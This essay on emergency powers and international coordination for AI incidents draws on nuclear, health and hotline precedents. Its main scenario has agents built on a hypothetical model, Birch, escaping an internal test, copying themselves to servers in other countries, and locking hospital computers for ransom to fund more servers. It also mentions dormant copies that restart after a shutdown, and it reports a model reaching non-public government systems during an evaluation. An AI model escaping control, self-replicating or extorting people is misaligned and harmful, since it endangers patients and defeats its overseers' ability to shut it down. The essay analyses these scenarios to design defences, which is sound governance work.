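There are good reasons to give officials broad powers for a short time. Legislators can't foresee every emergency, so a law that lists exactly what officials may do will probably leave out a power they turn out to need. An emergency can also unfold faster than a legislature can meet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours.

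Officials may use emergency powers for other purposes or never give them up. Justice Robert Jackson warned in the 1952 steel seizure case that such powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A government that can cut off computing could use that power against a newspaper or a rival party. India suspended internet access in Kashmir in August 2019, citing security, and did not restore full mobile service for 18 months.

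Some evidence suggests that broad emergency powers don't save lives. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared countries' constitutions and found that natural disasters of similar severity killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. This is a correlation, and countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways, but it counts against assuming that more power leads to a better response.

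Under American law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only issuing a notice. Presidents have kept the emergency over Iran going since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, so in practice ending one takes two-thirds of both houses.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers expire unless the legislature votes to extend them. The executive could act alone for only a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for about two months, but the next extension would need 60%, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%. Under this rule, 21 of the 100 US senators could eventually end an emergency by voting against an extension, whereas today 34 can keep one in force by upholding a veto.

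South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a majority vote after 21 days and a 60% vote for later extensions. But during Covid-19, the government declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary law instead, and ministers extended it for two years without those votes. A rule like Ackerman's would be just as easy to avoid in an AI emergency if officials could use another statute with weaker limits.

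Ackerman was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which the immediate danger usually fades. Stolen model weights would be as dangerous after a year as on the first day, and under his rule a small minority could then end measures that were still needed. The rule therefore suits sweeping powers, such as control over data centres, better than an order against one model. A court could renew an order against one model for as long as officials could show that the model was dangerous, while the legislature used the extra months to pass a permanent law.

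## Joint response by states

A court order against Birch would bind its developer and the data centres in one country, but copies of the model could run wherever someone rents out enough chips. Suppose agents built on Birch escape during an internal test in the United States. Some copies keep running there, while others move to rented servers in Ireland and Malaysia. The agents then lock hospital computers in Malawi and spend the ransom on more servers.

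A joint response would involve five acts.

| Act | What it would take in this case | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The US government tells the other three what escaped and how to recognise it | The developer hasn't noticed, or officials want to keep it quiet |
| Verifying | Ireland and Malaysia check the warning against records from their own data centres | The best evidence reveals trade secrets or spying methods |
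| Assisting | Engineers who know Birch help Malawi's hospitals recover | Malawi doesn't know whom to ask, or doesn't trust them |
| Containing | All three hosts cut off the copies at about the same time | One host refuses or acts late |
| Accounting afterwards | Investigators establish the cause, and governments settle who pays | The country with the most to lose holds the evidence |

The first warning should help other countries find the copies, even if it doesn't explain what went wrong. It could, for example, list the accounts the copies use and the network addresses they contact. But a rival government could use the same details to find out where to get a working copy of Birch, so US officials would have a reason to withhold them.

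Containment is especially hard to coordinate because one surviving copy can start again. If each of the three host states has an independent 80% chance of acting in time, the chance that all three do is 51%, and with ten it would be 11%. A shutdown in Ireland on Monday also achieves little if the copies there can move to Malaysia before Tuesday. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart once officials relax.

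Milder incidents have already crossed borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) notes that countries have not yet built a coordinated global response mechanism, and looks to nuclear safety and public health for lessons.

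### What states must report now

| Arrangement | What a state must do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention, 1986 | Tell countries that may be affected at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for another country's safety |
| Nuclear assistance convention, 1986 | Decide promptly whether it can help | A request from another country, which is free not to ask |
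| International Health Regulations, 2005 | Assess an urgent event within 48 hours, then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if it qualifies | A "yes" to two of four questions, or a case of certain diseases such as smallpox |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Keep the line working | None, since neither side has to call |
| US–Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Tell the other side immediately | An unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war |

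The four questions in the health regulations are whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread to other countries and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A government can answer them before it knows the cause. This is a good model for AI, because the answer to at least three of them would have been "yes" on the first day of the Birch incident, when nobody yet knew why the agents had escaped.

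### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away. The Soviet government had not warned any other country, and it announced an accident only that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it. Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after the explosion.

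The assistance convention soon proved useful. In 1987, after scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy machine, Brazil asked for help through the IAEA, and foreign specialists came to treat the injured.

The notification convention has worked less well when a government has something to hide. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear site called Mayak. Russia denied that anything had happened there, and no country ever reported a release.

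In both cases, instruments in other countries revealed what the government had not. Copies of Birch would give off no such signal, since they would look much like any other customer's software. Birch could also move, whereas inspectors know where the world's reactors are. Under the notification convention, states may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. A similar exception for military AI could cover far more, because armed forces and hospitals may use the same model.

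Assistance would also differ. The convention arranges help between governments, but the people who understand Birch work for a company whose rivals would learn a lot from watching them.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked China to confirm the report on 1 January. China answered on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence for days before a group of scientists published it on 11 January, and officials did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. WHO's emergency committee was split when it met that week, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

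The International Health Regulations contain no penalty for a late report, and WHO can't send investigators into a country without its agreement. But WHO can act on information from other sources, ask the government about it, and share what it knows if the government won't cooperate. An AI agreement should copy this power.

Countries that do report quickly can suffer for it. South Africa reported the Omicron variant to WHO on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that these countries were punishing it for good science.

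In a disease outbreak, patients go to hospitals and doctors talk to each other, so a government rarely controls all the evidence. But most of the evidence about Birch would be in one company's logs. The deadlines in the health regulations are also too long. A government could take three days and still comply, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions within hours.

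### Military hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take half a day to arrive and decode. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *USS Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the US aircraft taking off nearby were going to help the ship, so that Soviet commanders would not misread them.

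AI has already produced the kind of mistake that hotlines are for. In spring 2026, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly suggested it was carrying nuclear weapons material. The claim came from a chatbot's inaccurate answer, according to unnamed sources in TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked their own evidence and found the error. A call to Beijing might have given officials more time, but they would have had little reason to believe a denial.

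China has also left calls unanswered. After a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the US defence secretary.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked in 1967 because President Johnson knew where the American aircraft were going. If Birch attacked a Chinese power grid, the president might have to ask its developer whether the attack was deliberate, and the developer might not know. A hotline between two capitals also excludes other states, such as Ireland, Malaysia and Malawi.

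### Why a state would hide an incident

A government may conceal an incident even when disclosing it would leave everyone better off. Suppose a state learns that a model developed on its territory has escaped. The costs below are invented, and the last row assumes that other countries pay the full 30 for the aid.

| Choice | Cost to that state | Cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide it | 100 | 300 | 400 |
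| Report it | 40 in damage + 80 in lost advantage = 120 | 50 | 170 |
| Report it and receive aid worth 30 | 90 | 80 | 170 |

Without aid, the state hides the incident, because it loses 100 by hiding it and 120 by reporting it. Aid of 30 reduces the loss from reporting to 90, so the state reports. Other countries spend 30 on the aid and save 250. Because the state still loses 90, it has no reason to cause an incident to collect the aid.

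The state has to believe the promise of aid, because once it has reported, other countries have the warning and could refuse to pay, or impose restrictions as they did on South Africa. Aid worth 30 that arrives with probability *a* has an expected value of 30 × *a*, and the state needs that to be more than 20, so it will hide the incident unless it thinks the chance of getting the aid is above two in three. A fund that holds the money in advance would be more convincing than a pledge.

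Detection can also change the choice. More generally, the state should report if

*D* + *L* − *a* × *A* < *H* + *q* × *P*

where *D* is the damage it suffers after reporting, *L* is its lost advantage and *A* is the aid. *H* is the damage if it hides the incident, *q* is the chance that others find out anyway and *P* is the penalty they then impose. With no aid and a penalty of 100, the state reports if *q* is above 20%. After Chernobyl, *q* was close to 100% because of the fallout. For an AI incident it might be low, which makes aid more important.

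The formula leaves out the 300 in damage that hiding does to other countries. A better estimate of the worldwide damage would therefore not help much in predicting whether a selfish government would report, but it would show other countries how much to offer.

Lost advantage (*L*) is probably the most valuable number to estimate, and losses from disease outbreaks are a starting point. Peru lost roughly $770 million in trade and tourism after its 1991 cholera epidemic, and India lost about $2 billion after a 1994 plague outbreak that killed around 50 people. For AI, economists could measure how OpenAI's sales and contracts changed after it disclosed the Hugging Face breach. That would show the cost to a company, but not the loss of a military lead, which governments also fear.

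Researchers could estimate *q* by counting how often outsiders discovered an incident first, as Hugging Face did in July. This count would miss incidents that nobody discovered, so it would make concealment look harder than it is. They could estimate what earlier warning saves by comparing computer worms or outbreaks that began similarly but were discovered at different speeds. The value of aid is easier to study directly. Teams of officials from several countries could play through a simulated incident. The organisers would promise help to some teams, chosen at random, and see which teams report the incident.

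The calculation assumes that the government knows about the incident. A company first faces a similar choice about whether to tell the government, and a government can't pass on information that its companies withhold.

### What international law allows

The main legal duty of states is not to knowingly allow activities on their territory to harm other states. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, even though nobody had proved that Albania laid them.

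The duty is to make a reasonable effort, so a state can comply and still fail to prevent the harm. Ireland has done nothing wrong while it does not know that Birch is on its servers. If the United States knew of the escape and stayed silent, Malawi would have a strong argument against it by analogy with the Albanian mines. The United States would not automatically be responsible for the attack itself, since the developer is a private company. If Malaysia gets good evidence and ignores it, it may be in breach too.

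Governments disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries included a version of it in a list of voluntary norms. The UN's International Law Commission has drafted rules on preventing cross-border harm, but they cover only harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. To rely on these rules, Malawi would have to argue that locked hospital computers count because patients died.

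Suppose Ireland agrees to shut down its copies and Malaysia refuses. Foreign engineers can lawfully help in Ireland because it has consented. The question is whether anyone may disable the copies in Malaysia without its consent.

Malawi might call this a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they can't involve force. Malawi could use them only if Malaysia had breached a duty to it, so they would not be lawful if Malaysia had tried its best and failed. Malawi also probably lacks the skill to take this action, and states disagree about whether the United States could act on its behalf.

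A state can plead necessity even if Malaysia has done nothing wrong. The plea excuses an act that was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. In 1967, the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, in international waters. Britain bombed the Liberian-registered ship to burn the oil, and nobody protested. But courts rarely accept the plea. Hungary used it to justify abandoning a dam project that it said threatened its water supply, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice found that the danger was neither certain nor imminent enough.

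For Birch, necessity would require that:

- hospitals face grave danger now, which seems likely
- no lawful option remains, which isn't true if another call to Malaysia might work
- the action doesn't seriously damage Malaysia's own essential interests, so cutting power to a data centre that also serves Malaysian hospitals would probably fail
- the state taking action did not contribute to the danger

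The last condition is awkward for the United States, which has the best engineers for the job but let the developer train Birch. Malawi played no part in that, but it lacks the means to respond. Even a state that succeeds with the plea may have to pay for the damage it causes.

Bombing the data centre without Malaysia's consent would be a use of force, which the UN Charter forbids unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Any of the Council's five permanent members could veto authorisation, and it is unclear whether an attack by software that nobody controls would count as an armed attack.

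The law is less clear on quietly deleting the copies over the internet. France treats an unauthorised intrusion into its computer systems as a breach of sovereignty, while Britain has said that international law has no such rule specific to cyber operations. States have tolerated some operations of this kind. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers. German police then used those servers to send an update that removed the program from infected machines around the world, including in countries that had not taken part.

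Emotet was a criminal tool that no government wanted to keep. Malaysia might see a foreign operation in its data centre as spying, and the United States would react the same way if China deleted software in Texas. The safest solution is for host countries to agree in advance that, when another participating country presents specified evidence, a national official will isolate the suspect accounts within a few hours and review the decision afterwards. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime already requires its members to have a contact point available day and night, though China and Russia haven't joined.

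### Who investigates afterwards

At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that mostly blamed the operators. In 1992, the IAEA's advisers revised their conclusions to give much more weight to flaws in the reactor's design, which other reactors of the same type shared.

Air accident investigations are a better model because several countries take part from the start. The country where a plane crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of its designer, manufacturer and operator can send representatives. Its purpose is to prevent another crash, and courts deal with blame separately. For Birch, Malawi could lead, while the United States shared the developer's logs and the other hosts supplied records from their data centres. Malawi would need outside experts, and a common fund could pay for them.

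### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries with the most advanced models have agreed to create an incident channel, but they have published no rules for using it.

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security | US proposal, 20 September 2026 |
| Regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments announced it in writing, 25–26 September |
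| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments wrote that they had agreed to establish it |
| Memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries | China wrote that the militaries had agreed to conclude it as soon as possible |
| Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Announced orally by the US Treasury secretary, 20 November |
| Military hotline for accidental or unauthorised AI activity | Proposed by American and Chinese experts |

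US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the original proposal for an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out the dispute over chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept.

The leaders then met in Washington. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the White House, except that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence". The two governments issued separate statements, and neither is a treaty. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal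 AI agreement.

Bessent's later statements make the channel's status less clear. In early October he was still proposing a notification process, assuming Beijing would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026). On 10 November he again described the channel as something the countries planned to set up, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Most likely, the governments agreed to have a channel and then had to negotiate how it would work. A week after the November statement, no public document specified who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert.

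States have yet to settle much of the practical detail that a joint response to an AI emergency would need. By comparison, the annex to the 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union specified the cable route, a backup radio link and which side would supply which machines.

The understanding on military AI is even vaguer. After returning from a second meeting between Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In the case of the Chinese ship, humans were involved throughout and still nearly acted on a false report.

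In a speech on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British intelligence service MI6, called for crisis hotlines and incident reporting with China but announced no agreement. Lin (2026), in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, quotes Metreweli's reason for testing models before release: "Released models cannot be recalled."

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) has the most practical list of measures. Governments would agree on compatible incident categories and on what every report should contain. They would also name national contact points, set up secure channels and practise together. Microsoft also wants providers of large amounts of computing power to identify their customers and watch for signs of serious misuse, which would help Ireland and Malaysia find out who was renting servers for Birch. The company runs data centres in many countries, so it would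 receive some of the shutdown requests itself and has an interest in consistent rules. Still, the measures are cheap and would be useful even if the countries agreed on nothing else.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. Kelly and colleagues instead want the US and China to start talking regularly before the first crisis, and there is some historical support for both views.

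| Crisis | Agreement | Time taken | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 8 months | US disarmament proposals already included direct links between leaders |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Non-binding guidelines on nuclear emergencies | 5 to 6 years | Little |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions | 5 months | The guidelines written after Three Mile Island |
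| SARS, 2003 | New International Health Regulations | 2 years | WHO members had been revising the old ones since 1995 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic agreement | More than 5 years | No draft treaty |

The three faster agreements all followed a crisis, which fits Chatham House's argument, but in each case people had already done much of the thinking. After Chernobyl, negotiators finished in five months partly because experts had already spent years on guidelines that few governments cared about at the time. After COVID-19, a far deadlier crisis, countries started almost from scratch. They adopted an agreement in May 2025 but left one of the hardest questions, how to share dangerous viruses and the vaccines made from them, for a later annex.

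Five cases can't prove much, especially since they are well known. Three Mile Island did little harm outside the plant, which may explain the weak response better than the lack of a draft. The pandemic agreement also dealt with money and patents, which are harder to settle than a duty to send a warning.

A crisis can also push countries apart. If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model to shut down American hospitals, Congress might prefer sanctions to a treaty. The 2001 collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter jet, and the 2023 flight of a Chinese balloon over the United States, made it harder for the two governments to talk when they most needed to.

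Regular contact is vulnerable to the same problem. China suspended several military dialogues with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Lower-level, technical contacts may last longer. American and Soviet naval officers kept meeting under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, even when relations were bad in the early 1980s. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the Beijing analyst Wang Zichen sees the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to keep relations stable beyond the two leaders' personal relationship.

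Waiting for a crisis is an especially bad plan for AI because the first one might be irreversible. States could negotiate after Chernobyl because the damage, though terrible, was limited. If Birch's weights spread to thousands of computers, a treaty five months later would be too late to recover them.

Officials can write the text of an agreement now, even if Chatham House is right that leaders won't sign anything ambitious until they are frightened. The United States and China could start with a single rule, adapted from the 1971 accidents agreement. Each would tell the other within six hours of learning that a model was acting outside its developer's control and had reached computers in another country, even if nobody had been hurt. They could test the rule in an exercise based on the Medicare incident, which crossed a border and, as far as anyone knows, did no serious harm.
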